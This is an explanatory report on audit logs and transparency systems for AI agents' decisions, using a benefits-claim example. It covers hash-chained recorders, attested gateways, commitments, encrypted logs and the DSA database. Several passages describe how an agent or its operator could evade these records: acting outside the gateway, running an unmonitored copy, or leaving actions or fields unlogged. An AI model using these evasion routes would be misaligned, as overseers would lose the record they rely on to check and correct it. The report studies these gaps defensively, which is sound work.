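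The Agent Flight Recorder gathers the eight fields, links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then publishes a hash for the batch, linked to the previous one, on a public blockchain. In tests, recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. With 100 actions to a batch, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At 10,000 decisions a day, the cheaper option would cost the agency about 23 cents a day.

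Their threat model assumes that an attacker eventually takes over the agent's computer. Records from before the takeover are protected once their batch hash is on the blockchain, but anything the computer writes afterwards could be false. In a log of 10,000 simulated actions, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history that the researchers tried. A hash chain alone missed all the forks and any changes to the final entry, since no later entry depended on it.

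Those tests covered tampering with records of actions that the recorder had already captured. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete record, because the recorder does not capture actions that bypass the gateway. If the benefits agent has a password for the case database, it can change a decision there directly. The gateway takes control of the record away from the agent, but the agency operating the agent keeps its own control. It could switch the recorder off, or give a caseworker a second route into the database for emergencies.

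Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, tries to close the first of these routes by letting the agent act only if its actions are recorded. A wrapper around the agent's tools hashes the inputs and outputs of each call, and a separate service signs the result. The service rejects any attempt to use an undeclared tool or to act without a signed record. Smaller programs called audit agents, some of them language models, read the records as they arrive and compare them with a written specification of what the agent may do. If something looks wrong, the system can require an explanation, block a tool or pause the agent. Gupta concludes that the agent can't perform an operation undetected, but that follows only if every tool refuses calls that don't come through the wrapper.

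Gupta tested the system in 150 runs. It took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring, and it slowed the agents by less than 6.5 percent. A delay of about 12 seconds would leave time to stop a letter that goes out the next morning, but perhaps not an instant payment. The signed records allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in only 85 percent of runs, even though every call was supposed to pass through the wrapper.

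The other figures are uncertain because the text and the results table disagree. The text reports a 12.4 percent improvement in detection time, but the table's figures imply 45 percent. The time to stop a violation is about 6 seconds in the text and 9.2 seconds in the table, and the false alarm rate is under 7 percent in the text and 9 percent in the table.

### Records made by the other party

The party that receives an action can also record it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records. A shared identifier travels with the request so that an auditor can later match these records. They want the records stored separately from the agent because, they argue, an agent's records about itself can't give a third party evidence that the agent is unable to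 deny.

In their example, a traveller asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If only one of the three agents kept records, its owner could blame the other two. By comparing records from all three, the traveller can find where "cheap" was left out of the request.

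The agent's operator can hide an action from such an arrangement only if the other party cooperates or nobody else sees the action. Each party can still omit or falsify its own records, but a lie will usually conflict with what another party recorded. The main difficulty is coordination, because banks, employers and software suppliers must keep compatible records and pass on the identifier. Each party also knows only its own part. The bank could confirm that a payment of 600 went to a certain account, but not whether the recipient was entitled to it, and the claimant could confirm the refusal and her own income without knowing which version of the agent had made the decision.

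Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a variant that needs fewer resources, in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with, over their existing connection. They note that this requires more trust in whoever runs each agent.

### Records made inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement of exactly which program is running there, which is called remote attestation. If the agency's gateway ran in such an area, the audit office could check that it matched a published version. If the agency then modified the gateway to skip certain refusals, the attestation would reveal the change.

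Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest adding trusted hardware to their recorder in the future, so that a third party could check that the operator left it switched on instead of assuming so. They warn that an attacker could still steal an attestation key, or an action could take a route outside the protected area. Zhang also plans to use trusted hardware, to defend PunkGo against people with full control of the machine. Neither project has built this yet, so their measurements do not include its overhead. Outsiders would also have to trust the company that made the processor.

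The agency could get around an attested gateway by running a second copy of the agent on another server without a gateway. The first server would still produce valid attestations. To prevent this, the agency would have to lock the credentials for making payments and changing case files inside the protected hardware, so that a second copy could not carry out its decisions. Someone outside the agency would then have to confirm that no other credentials existed.

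### Numbered entries and "nothing happened" entries

Each way of making records can miss actions, so designers add checks that reveal gaps. The simplest is consecutive numbering. PunkGo numbers its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a missing number 6 would reveal a deletion. But PunkGo assigns the number when it adds the entry, so the numbering can't reveal an action that never reached the kernel.

Numbers reveal omissions only if someone assigns them before the outcomes are logged. The agency's website could number each claim on arrival and show the number to the claimant. If the log then had outcomes for claims 4416 and 4418 but not 4417, a monitor would know which case to ask about. This would not catch a paper claim that a clerk never entered, because that claim would have no number.

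A long gap between entries is ambiguous too, because the agent may have been idle or the recorder may have been off. Regular entries help to distinguish the two. PunkGo makes an entry at fixed intervals when it tops up the agents' budgets, which also shows that the kernel was running. The benefits log could include a signed entry every five minutes giving the number of decisions the agent had made, even if it was zero. If a claimant produced a signed refusal letter from 10:04 p.m., and the entry for 10:00 to 10:05 recorded zero decisions, the agency would have signed two contradictory statements. Nobody would know the count was wrong unless she produced the letter.

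The Agent Flight Recorder's linked batches provide a coarser check. A monitor can tell if a whole batch is missing, but not if the recorder left one action out of a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues also point out that an operator could delay publishing a batch, so someone outside the operator's organization has to watch for late ones.

### Matching requests with outcomes

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) applies double-entry bookkeeping to AI systems that generate text or images. Kamimura was responding to a January 2026 incident in which, according to the draft, the AI system Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that its safeguards were working. Outsiders couldn't check whether the system had refused anything.

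Under this scheme, the system logs every request before it considers whether to refuse. It later logs exactly one outcome, which is a refusal, a generated result or an error. The totals therefore have to satisfy

$$\text{requests} = \text{refusals} + \text{results} + \text{errors}$$

For benefits, the equation would be claims received = grants + refusals + errors + claims still open. Say the log contains 1,000 claims, 610 grants, 370 refusals and 12 errors. Eight claims have no outcome, and a monitor can ask whether the agency is still working on them or has left their outcomes out of the log. The monitor also has to match each claim to its outcome, because the totals would still balance if one claim had two outcomes and another had none.

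This check could expose the missing grant in the housing case. If the agent logged the start of each run, the 9 p.m. run would appear as a request without an outcome. But if the agent logged neither the start of that run nor its result, the totals would still be equal. Kamimura says that the scheme can't detect a request that nobody logged, and that trusted hardware would not by itself prove that the system had logged every request. Deleting both a request and its outcome would also keep the totals equal, but anyone with an earlier tree head could detect the deletion from an append-only log.

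The scheme is weaker on context. A refusal entry must identify the request but doesn't have to give a reason, and the request entry doesn't have to include the model or the policy. An agency could follow the format exactly and still not explain to the claimant why it refused her.

### Refusing any action without a receipt

All these checks look for omissions afterwards. A relying party can prevent some omissions by refusing to act on anything without a receipt, as Birkholz and colleagues advise. PunkGo and Gupta's wrapper both complete the record of a command after it has run, so a crash in between can leave an action without a record. But if the bank demands a receipt first, the agency has to log the grant before any money moves.

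The bank would receive a payment order with a signed decision and a receipt from the archive. It would check both signatures and the inclusion proof, then confirm that the account and amount matched the decision and that it hadn't already paid on the same receipt. Without the last two checks, the agency could log one grant and reuse its receipt for other payments. The agency could still avoid all these checks by paying through another bank that didn't require receipts.

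When the agency stops a benefit, the bank normally receives no instruction that it could reject. The agency could instead set up each award as a standing order that the bank cancels only when it receives a logged decision to stop. An unlogged stop would then have no effect, but payments would also continue if the log were down when the agency had a good reason to stop them.

A standing order can't help with a first refusal, because no payment is involved and the agency can refuse by doing nothing. It would be better to require a receipt when the claimant files her claim. The website could log a hash of the claim and immediately give her the receipt. The agency would then have a fixed period, say 30 days, to log an outcome. If it didn't, her receipt and a full copy of the log would together prove that it had received the claim but recorded no decision. A monitor could list all such claims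 without waiting for complaints, as long as each logged outcome identified its claim.

The agency could still fail to issue the first receipt, but the claimant would know she hadn't received one, and the audit office could file test claims to check whether the website issued receipts reliably. Receipts wouldn't cover people who never file, though. If the agency's chatbot wrongly tells someone that her income is too high to apply, it has in effect refused her without creating a claim.

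### Who can still leave something out

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies a log for agents that use the proposed Agent Transfer Protocol. A governance platform issues each agent's identity, signs the statements about the agent and runs the log. Hood argues that because the agent doesn't hold the signing key, it can't "forge, alter, or omit its own audit records".

This protects against a hijacked agent hiding its actions. But the draft allows only the platform to submit entries, so the platform could hide an agent's suspension by not logging it. If it rejects a statement, it notes the rejection only in its own operational records. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could refuse valid statements, backdate entries or show different people different logs, but leaves the rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version. If the benefits agency or its supplier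 ran the platform, the organisation under scrutiny would control the record.

The log also covers much less than the term "audit records" might suggest. The draft requires it to accept five kinds of event, none of which is an action the agent takes in its work: the creation and revocation of an agent's identity, and the agent's suspension, reinstatement or deprecation. Even if the platform logged every one of these events, the claimant could learn from the log that the agent existed on the night of the refusal, but not that it had refused her.

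One step in the draft is also circular. The log entry for a new agent has to contain the agent's identifier, which is a hash of its founding document, but that document has to include the receipt for the log entry before the platform computes the identifier.

### What exists so far

Most of these designs are prototypes or drafts. None of them comes with a public log of what agents have done in real use.

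| Design | What exists | Is there a public log? |
|---|---|---|
| PunkGo (Zhang) | An open-source prototype, tested on one desktop computer | No |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | About 1,500 lines of Python, tested mainly on simulated work and on 38 actions from real coding agents | No, only batch hashes on a test blockchain |
| Verifiability-First Agents (Gupta) | An experimental system, tested in 150 runs | None described |
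| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | One person's draft, with an expiry date of 27 November 2026 | Public by design, but with no requirement to log agents' actions |
| Refusal records (Kamimura) | One person's draft and a proof of concept from the same organisation, with no known outside implementations | No |
| SCITT (Birkholz and colleagues) | A proposed IETF standard | It specifies how logs should work and does not provide one |

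## How secret and personal data can be logged

The agency can't publish the full entry for the refused claim because it includes the claimant's income and personal details. The entry may also include parts of the agent's instructions and software that the supplier treats as trade secrets. But if the agency left all this out, the log wouldn't contain enough information to settle the appeal. Several techniques let an operator log data that outsiders can't read, from blacking out a few fields to proving a fact about an entry while keeping the whole entry hidden.

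### Redacted entries

The agency could publish each entry with the sensitive fields blacked out. For the housing claim, the public version might show the refusal, the limit of 1,800 and the agent's version number, but not the claimant's number or income. A charity could count refusals by version and notice a sudden change in the limit, but it couldn't tell whether a claimant's income was above the limit.

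Redaction also gives the agency back some of the control it lost to the log. The agency can't alter what it has published, but it decides what to publish. It could hide the version number on nights when a faulty version was running and call the number a trade secret. Hicks observes that companies are often extremely reluctant to disclose anything they can describe as commercially confidential. Companies can also cite privacy, as Uber did to impede a challenge by drivers who wanted information about the system they were subject to.

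Hicks explains that an operator can redact sensitive data either before an entry reaches the log or when someone asks to see it. If the agency blacks out the income beforehand, the log holds only the blacked-out version, and the agency can later supply any figure it likes. If the log holds the full entry, the agency can't change the figure later, but the log operator can read it, and an outsider can't check a redacted copy against the entry's hash. The agency needs a way to commit to the income in the log without showing it to anybody.

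### Why a plain hash gives the number away

A hash seems to do this, since nobody can run a good hash function backwards. But anyone can run it forwards on guesses. Suppose the claimant's number is 123456789 and the entry contains its SHA-256 hash, which begins 15e2b0d3. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers. At ten million hashes a second, a computer can try them all in

$$\frac{10^9}{10^7} = 100 \text{ seconds}$$

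When a guess produces the hash beginning 15e2b0d3, the snoop has found her number. The snoop could also save the billion results and use them to look up every other claimant in the log. Incomes are even easier to guess, because there are only about 10,000 whole amounts up to 10,000. Hashing the entire entry at once doesn't reliably help, because a former partner who already knows the claimant's number, her address and the date of the decision has only the income left to guess.

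### Adding a secret random value

The remedy is to mix in a long random value that nobody can guess. For data $m$ and a random value $r$ of 256 bits, the agency publishes

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

A hash $c$ of the data $m$ combined with a random value is called a commitment. There are about $10^{77}$ possible random values, so a snoop who guesses the right claimant number still can't confirm it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction with SHA-256 and lists two properties that a commitment must have. It must be hiding, so that $c$ reveals nothing about $m$, and binding, so that whoever made it can't later pass off different data as the original.

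The agency could print $r$ in the refusal letter as a code for the claimant to scan. Her phone joins the decision in the letter to $r$, hashes them and compares the result with the log entry. It then uses the inclusion proof to check that the entry is under the tree head. If both checks pass, she knows that the log records exactly the decision she received, although nobody else can read the decision from the log. If the agency later claimed that the entry gave a different income, it would have to find another random value that produced the same $c$, which would mean breaking the hash function.

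The claimant needs to receive $r$ with the letter. If the agency supplied it only on request, it could refuse or say it had lost the value, and she would be left with 64 meaningless characters. The agency also has to choose a new value for every entry. If every entry used the same value, any claimant who received it could try the billion possible numbers against everyone else's entries.

A hash commitment hides data only from people with limited computing power. Frankle and colleagues point out that for very sensitive records a Pedersen commitment can hide the data from anyone, however powerful their computers. It works with remainders:

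$$c = g^m h^r \bmod p$$

With $g = 2$, $h = 3$ and $p = 23$, a commitment to the value 4 with the random value 2 is $2^4 \times 3^2 = 144$, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. The value 5 with the random value 6 also gives 6, and so does every other value from 0 to 10 with a suitable random value. Someone who sees the 6 therefore learns nothing about the value behind it. This also makes the commitment less binding, because an agency with enough computing power could find a second pair of numbers that gives the same result and claim it had committed to a different value. Real systems use numbers far too large for that with today's methods.

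### Checking a redacted entry

Commitments also make redaction easier to police. The agency can commit to each field separately and let the entry's hash cover all the commitments:

$$c_1 = H(\text{refusal} \,\|\, r_1), \quad c_2 = H(1940 \,\|\, r_2), \quad c_3 = H(1800 \,\|\, r_3)$$

$$\text{entry} = c_1 \,\|\, c_2 \,\|\, c_3$$

The agency opens the decision and the limit to the public by publishing them with $r_1$ and $r_3$. The income stays hidden, but anyone can see that a value exists and that the agency can no longer change it. The claimant has $r_2$, so she can open the income herself or let the charity do so.

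The agency still chooses which fields to withhold, so it should log its rule for doing so in advance. A monitor can then flag any entry that withholds a field the rule leaves public. The monitor can also compare how often the agency withholds a field in different kinds of decisions. If the agency withheld the version number in 40 percent of refusals and 3 percent of grants, someone should investigate the difference.

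The audit office can check fields that have to stay closed by picking entries at random and making the agency open them in private. It should pick the entries only after the agency has logged the commitments. If 1 percent of the closed incomes differ from the payslips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that differs.

An agency shouldn't benefit from refusing to open an entry, so a tribunal could treat a closed field as if it supported the claimant's case. None of this helps with information that the agency never committed to, such as a caseworker's note kept in a separate file.

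### Erasing data from a log that nobody can delete from

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the agency must erase personal data once it no longer needs them and any legal retention period has ended. People can sometimes demand erasure sooner. But deleting an entry from the middle of a log would break the proofs that depend on it.

So that data can be deleted later, the agency usually logs only the commitment and keeps the data and the random value in an ordinary database. When the data has to be deleted, the agency deletes both. The commitment stays in the log and the proofs still work, but outsiders can no longer test guesses about the data against it.

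The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, broadly accepts this method. According to its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a salted hash (one with a random value mixed in) should no longer be linkable to the original data once the operator deletes the random value. This holds only if the value was long, random and never leaked, and if nobody has broken the hash function. Until the value is deleted, the hash counts as personal data. The EDPB generally considers plain hashes insufficient on a public blockchain. It is more positive about commitments that hide data perfectly, such as Pedersen commitments, because they are useless once the data and the random value are gone.

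The EDPB's guidelines aren't entirely consistent. One passage recommends logging personal data only as proof that a record exists, for instance with a keyed hash or a commitment. Another advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. A cautious agency would therefore choose a perfectly hiding commitment. The guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them don't apply to chains that one organisation controls for its own use, although the EDPB suggests that the protective measures could be useful there too. They are therefore a good but not conclusive indication of what regulators expect of a transparency log with a single operator.

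The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If the designers made no provision for deletion, the operator may have to delete the whole blockchain. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected to this in response to the April 2025 draft, arguing that the guidelines did not reflect how blockchains operate. The final version of July 2026 kept the warning, and Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* found very few changes overall.

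Whether a commitment is personal data can also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The commitment is personal data for the agency while the agency keeps the claimant's file and the random value. It may be anonymous for a university that witnesses the log, if the university has no realistic way to identify the claimant. That can change, since re-identification generally gets easier as techniques improve and more information becomes available. The consultation on the EDPB draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026).

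An agency could abuse erasure by deleting the random value a week before the appeal, which would destroy the evidence but leave every proof valid. It should therefore keep the value until every deadline for appeal has passed, and log each deletion as a separate event. If the claimant kept her letter, she could still open the commitment after the agency had deleted its copy of the value.

In some cases, the EDPB allows an operator to correct a mistake in a record by adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one. The agency could log a new commitment to an income of 1,490 and leave the old commitment in place. If the law required the agency to erase the wrong figure, it could also delete the random value used in the old commitment. The EDPB also says that where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, people must be able to contest a decision whatever the blockchain records.

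### Encrypting entries for the subject and the auditor

A commitment is useful only to someone who receives the data separately. The agency could instead encrypt the entry and log the result, so that people with the right keys can read it. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes VAMS, a system that works this way. It records requests for personal data, such as British police requests to phone companies or researchers' requests for medical records. Each request goes into the log encrypted for the person it concerns and for the auditors.

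That person has to find the right entries without anyone else being able to tell which ones are theirs. VAMS assumes that the person has two private identifiers, one that they share with the organisation making the request and one that they share with the organisation holding the data. It uses the first as a key to encrypt the second together with a counter $n$, and the result labels the entry:

$$\text{label} = \text{Enc}_{\text{id}_1}(\text{id}_2 \,\|\, n)$$

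The person computes the label for each value of $n$ in turn and looks it up, stopping when the log has no entry under that label. The labels look random and unconnected to an outsider. If an official skipped a number, anyone who stopped at the gap would miss all later requests, so the auditor should check the numbering.

Short identifiers, like the nine-digit claimant number, can be guessed by trying every possibility. Hicks and colleagues recommend passing the first identifier through a deliberately slow function before using it as a key. If each guess took a tenth of a second, one computer would need about three years to try a billion numbers, but a thousand computers would need little more than a day. Long random identifiers are safer, and the designers suggest that people could keep them in a password manager.

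They built VAMS twice, once with Trillian, open-source software for logs and log-backed maps, and once with Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain that only approved members can join. Both ran on small rented cloud machines:

| | Trillian | Hyperledger Fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a request | 35 milliseconds | 65 milliseconds |
| Retrieving a request | 14 milliseconds | 66 milliseconds |
| Maximum requests per second | 102 | 40 |

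British authorities made about 750,000 requests for communications data a year, or roughly one every nine seconds during working hours, so either version would be fast enough to log them. At the Trillian version's top speed, the benefits agency could log 10,000 decisions in under two minutes.

Storing encrypted entries in a permanent log is a serious risk, because a thief who obtained the auditor's key could read every old entry. The EDPB also warns that even the best encryption will eventually fail if the blockchain is kept indefinitely. The agency could avoid this by logging only a commitment and sending the encrypted entry to the auditor separately. If it also sent the claimant and the auditor the random value used in that commitment, it couldn't give them different versions of the decision.

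### Statistics that outsiders can recompute

The public can't read encrypted entries, so it needs statistics about them. VAMS lets people check the auditor's statistics using a method adapted from a voting scheme. Suppose every benefit decision has yes-or-no fields, such as "refused" and "has children". The auditor turns each record into three shares. For every field, two shares contain the true answer and one contains the false answer. The auditor then mixes everyone's shares together and publishes them.

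If there are $N$ decisions and $R$ refusals, each refusal adds two shares marked "refused" and every other decision adds one:

$$2R + (N - R) = N + R$$

Subtracting $N$, the number of decisions, from the number of shares that say "refused" gives the number of refusals. With 1,000 decisions and 370 refusals, 1,370 shares say "refused". The claimant can look for her own three shares, and anyone can redo the count. The shares give only an estimate for combinations such as "refused and has children". In a test on a million artificial records, the error was under 2 percent for pairs of answers that occurred in at least about 11 percent of records, and larger for rarer pairs.

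The shares also have to be hard to put back together. Hicks and colleagues calculate how many fields a record can have before the chance of reconstructing it exceeds 0.01 percent. In a set of 10,000 people, the limit is 14 fields if a snoop already knows one of a person's three shares, and 6 if the snoop knows two.

However, the tags that let people find their shares seem to undo this protection. Each tag is a hash of the entry's label and the share's number. The labels are visible in the log, so an outsider could hash every label with 1, 2 and 3, regroup the shares and recover each record by majority vote. A secret random value in each tag would prevent this, as it does for the claimant's number.

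Ordinary totals can also leak information. If a village's total number of refusals rises from 41 on Monday to 42 on Tuesday, a neighbour who knows that only one person there was waiting for a decision learns that this person was refused. The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines warn that many techniques can extract information about individuals from data that seem to describe only groups.

### Court orders that the target must not see

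VAMS suits medical records better than live criminal investigations, because a suspect who checked the log would find out about the request. Frankle and colleagues designed their system for US court orders that require technology companies to hand over a user's data. Courts often seal these orders from the public and forbid the company to tell the user.

Some secrecy is necessary, but in *Reforming ECPA's Secret Docket*, Smith (2012), a federal magistrate judge, complains that surveillance orders remain secret long after the investigation ends. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order with basic facts, such as the type of data and the length of the seal. Forgery is another risk, besides courts forgetting to unseal orders. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

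In Frankle and colleagues' design, a judge who signs an order logs the date the seal expires and a commitment to the order. The law enforcement agency logs a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. If the judge refuses, the public at least knows that the order exists and is overdue to be unsealed.

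Courts also publish totals without revealing their own figures to each other. Each judge splits a number into random shares and sends one to each of twelve appeals courts. In a simplified example with three appeals courts, where only the last two digits of a sum count, a judge with 7 orders might send 52, 88 and 67, which add up to 207. A judge with 4 orders might send 31, 45 and 28, which add up to 104. Each appeals court adds the shares it received, giving 83, 133 and 95. These add up to 311, and the last two digits give the total of 11 orders. No court learns either judge's number unless all three pool the shares they received.

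The appeals courts' servers took less than 20 seconds to compute a sum over 1,000 simulated judges. When all the judges took part in the calculation directly, a sum over 300 of them took almost eight minutes. Counting how many judges had exceeded a threshold was much slower and took tens of minutes for large groups, which is acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

### Proving a fact about hidden data

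The proof that a request matches an order is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. In the benefits case, suppose the tax authority logs a commitment to the claimant's income, and the agency has to prove that it used the same figure.

The small Pedersen commitments can show how this works. Let the income be 4. The tax authority uses the random value 9 and gets 12, and the agency uses 2 and gets 6. Dividing one by the other cancels the income and leaves only a power of 3:

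$$\frac{12}{6} = 2, \qquad 3^{9-2} = 3^7 = 2187, \qquad 2187 \bmod 23 = 2$$

The agency now has to show that it knows the exponent, 7, without disclosing it. It picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of $3^5$, which is 13. The checker replies with a random challenge, 3. The agency computes $5 + 3 \times 7 = 26$ and sends 4, the remainder after division by 11, because powers of 3 repeat every eleven steps here. The checker confirms that both sides agree:

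$$3^4 \bmod 23 = 12, \qquad 13 \times 2^3 \bmod 23 = 12$$

An agency that didn't know the exponent could prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges. With realistic numbers, its chance of guessing the challenge is negligible. The checker learns nothing useful, because anyone could invent a similar exchange by choosing the challenge and the answer first and working backwards to the opening number. If the agent had used 1,940 and the tax authority had committed to 1,490, the incomes wouldn't cancel and the agency couldn't produce a valid proof.

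To make the proof, the agency needs the tax authority's random value as well as its own. Frankle and colleagues solve this in the court system by having judges include their own random value in the sealed order. They use a more general method, called a SNARK, which replaces the exchange with one short proof that anyone can check later. Their software can prove that a commitment has the same contents as another commitment, or as one of up to 1,000 others. The second option hides which judge's order authorised the request.

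Each proof is 287 bytes. In 2018 tests on a 16-core computer, making a proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. Checking that two commitments matched took a few milliseconds, and checking that a commitment matched one of 1,000 took about a third of a second. Whoever makes the proofs needs key files of hundreds of megabytes. Somebody also has to generate these keys from random numbers and then destroy the numbers, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. Several institutions can do this together, and then only one of them needs to be honest to prevent forgery.

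MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

### What each side can see

| | VAMS | Sealed court orders |
|---|---|---|
| The public | That requests exist, and statistics it can recompute | That orders exist, when seals expire, proofs that requests match orders, and totals |
| The auditor | The contents of every request | No auditor reads everything. The public can ask for further proofs, and a judge decides if the agency refuses |
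| The subject | Every request about them | The same as the public, until a court opens the order |

Hicks and colleagues criticise the court design for relying on a trusted setup to generate the keys, and for building compliance into cryptographic proofs instead of using existing auditors. They argue more strongly that some rules require human interpretation. Software can prove that the account in a request matches the account in an order, but not that the request was necessary and proportionate. In the benefits case, it could prove that the logged income was above 1,800, but not that two people lived together as a couple. The income proof would also be valid for the misread figure of 1,940 if the only commitment to the claimant's income was the agency's own.

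The VAMS auditor can make such judgements after reading the full request. But the public can check only the statistics, so it has to trust the auditor's judgement of each case.

Both designs also depend on the two sides of a request not colluding. If the police and the phone company agree to log nothing, neither log contains any trace of what they did. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges check the log when the data are presented as evidence in court, but that wouldn't help people whose cases never reach court. The benefits agency both makes the decisions and logs them, so it could leave a decision out of the log without anyone else's help. The claimant would therefore still need a receipt from the day she filed her claim.

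## What happens after a decision is published

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a claimant housing support, and the transparency system works as intended. The refusal is in the log, the claimant holds a receipt and the random value that opens her entry, and everyone sees the same tree head. To get the support, she still has to notice the mistake, show that the refusal was wrong, and take the case to somebody who can order the agency to pay.

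### From the log entry to back payment

The refusal letter tells her about the refusal, and a monitoring service could alert her to decisions that the agency doesn't tell her about. Hicks considers such alerts useful because they spare people from searching, but an alert doesn't give anyone the right to object. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice. For example, outsiders took more than a year to spot the first unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1.

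Next she needs evidence. Her log entry contains an income of 1,940 and hashes of the payslips. She hashes the files she uploaded and gets the same values, which shows that the agency already had payslips for 1,490 when it refused her. The payslips prove the mistake, and the log prevents the agency from claiming that she sent them later.

A tribunal also has to accept the evidence. Hicks explains that admissibility can depend on who produced the data, whether anyone altered them, what network they crossed and how they were stored. The agency's signature and the Merkle tree address the first two once the data are logged. They don't cover the hours between the upload and the log entry, when another program read the figure off the payslip. Hicks advises designers to decide what form the evidence will take before a system produces any. A tribunal judge is unlikely to recompute hashes, so the archive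 that runs the log might have to supply a plain statement of what the proof establishes and an expert to answer questions.

The agency needs protection too, since a claimant could post a doctored letter online. Hicks wants people to be able to prove the truth about their own records but not lie about them. The commitment in the log does both, because the original letter will match it and a letter with an altered figure won't.

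It may not be possible to tell from one case why the agent failed. The 1,940 could come from a smudge on one payslip, or the program could be swapping digits on every payslip from a particular payroll company. Hicks suggests weighing individual evidence together with aggregate evidence, such as error rates. If the tribunal had already overturned 40 of 50 refusals involving that company's payslips, a smudge would be an unlikely explanation. It would then make sense for the tribunal to order that every such refusal be reopened, including those of people who never appealed.

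The claimant might also accept the figure and dispute the rule, perhaps by arguing that the limit should be higher for a household with a disabled child. Software that checks whether the agent followed its rules can't help settle that dispute. The log can show what the limit was and who set it, but only a court or tribunal can decide whether it was lawful. If she wins on either ground, the tribunal can order payment from the date of the refusal, and the agency logs the new decision after the old one.

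### The case against relying on publication

Some critics think that governments publish information as an easy substitute for regulating behavior. Etzioni (2014) argues in *The Limits of Transparency* that transparency can help regulation but can't replace it. Most people are busy with work and family and lack the training to judge the data. A hospital with a low death rate may be good, or it may turn away complicated cases and send dying patients to hospices. People could misread a log of benefit decisions in the same way. A low refusal rate could mean that the agent applies lenient standards, or that the agency's chatbot talks people out of applying.

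Etzioni adds that companies have little reason to publish reliable and readable information unless a regulator requires it, so transparency depends on the regulation it is supposed to replace. Etzioni (2016) later argues in *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* that the public can rely less on transparency as the potential harm grows and the information becomes harder to understand.

In England, for example, local councils had to publish datasets in place of audits, including every transaction of £500 or more. Ministers hoped that "armchair auditors" would go through the data, but Ferry and Eckersley (2014) report that most citizens found this very difficult because councils published raw data with very little context. The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the change had weakened accountability.

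Publication can also help an operator deflect blame. Hicks compares it with a nutrition label, which doesn't stop anyone from eating the food. A company can still train a model on a dataset with flaws listed on its label, and may point to the label when something goes wrong. Officials who expect scrutiny may also keep fewer records or manipulate performance figures.

Ferry and Eckersley don't think the English experience is conclusive. In rural India, grassroots organisations got officials to post details of financial transactions outside public buildings. They taught young people, many with little schooling, to interpret the figures and phone colleagues in outlying areas to ask whether the goods and services had arrived. Officials had to return significant sums. In China, internet users saw a photograph of an official, Yang Dacai, grinning at the scene of a fatal bus crash and wearing an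 expensive watch. They found pictures of him wearing several other expensive watches and asked how he could afford them on a government salary. He lost his post and went to prison for 14 years after admitting corruption.

Publicity worked in both cases because people knew what to look for, and in Yang's case a court could punish what they found. The claimant is better placed to check a decision than Etzioni's busy voter, because she knows her own income and badly wants the money. But Etzioni's objection still applies to patterns across thousands of cases, which only a charity or an auditor would have time to find.

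Hicks also replies that if logging is cheap and cheating the log is expensive, an honest operator will have lower costs than a dishonest one and should win customers. Competition might discipline a company, but the benefits agency has no competitors.

The evidence on either side is thin. The political scientist Bruce Cain, replying to a defence of transparency by Bass, Brian and Eisen, complained that political science had produced "shockingly little empirical research" on the subject. The American Interest's *The Limits of Transparency* (2015) reprints his comment.

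### Billions of moderation decisions in one database

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since created a very large test case. It requires online platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, hide a product listing or suspend an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), this is the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed contents. Each statement gives the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, the law or contract term the user broke, any use of automation, and the ways to seek redress. Under a looser rule in the EU's AI Act, people affected by some decisions based on high-risk AI are entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

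Platforms also send their statements to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Its front page shows 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the latest 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms describe 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

The platforms write the statements themselves. Under the European Commission's *API and Schema*, they must describe the facts in up to 5,000 characters, choose a category and a type of content, and name the law or contract term. Linking to the rule is optional, as is marking content as illegal as well as contrary to the platform's terms. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the public version leaves out personal data, the redress options and the moderated content itself. A reader can therefore learn that a platform removed a video for "violence" but can't watch the video to check.

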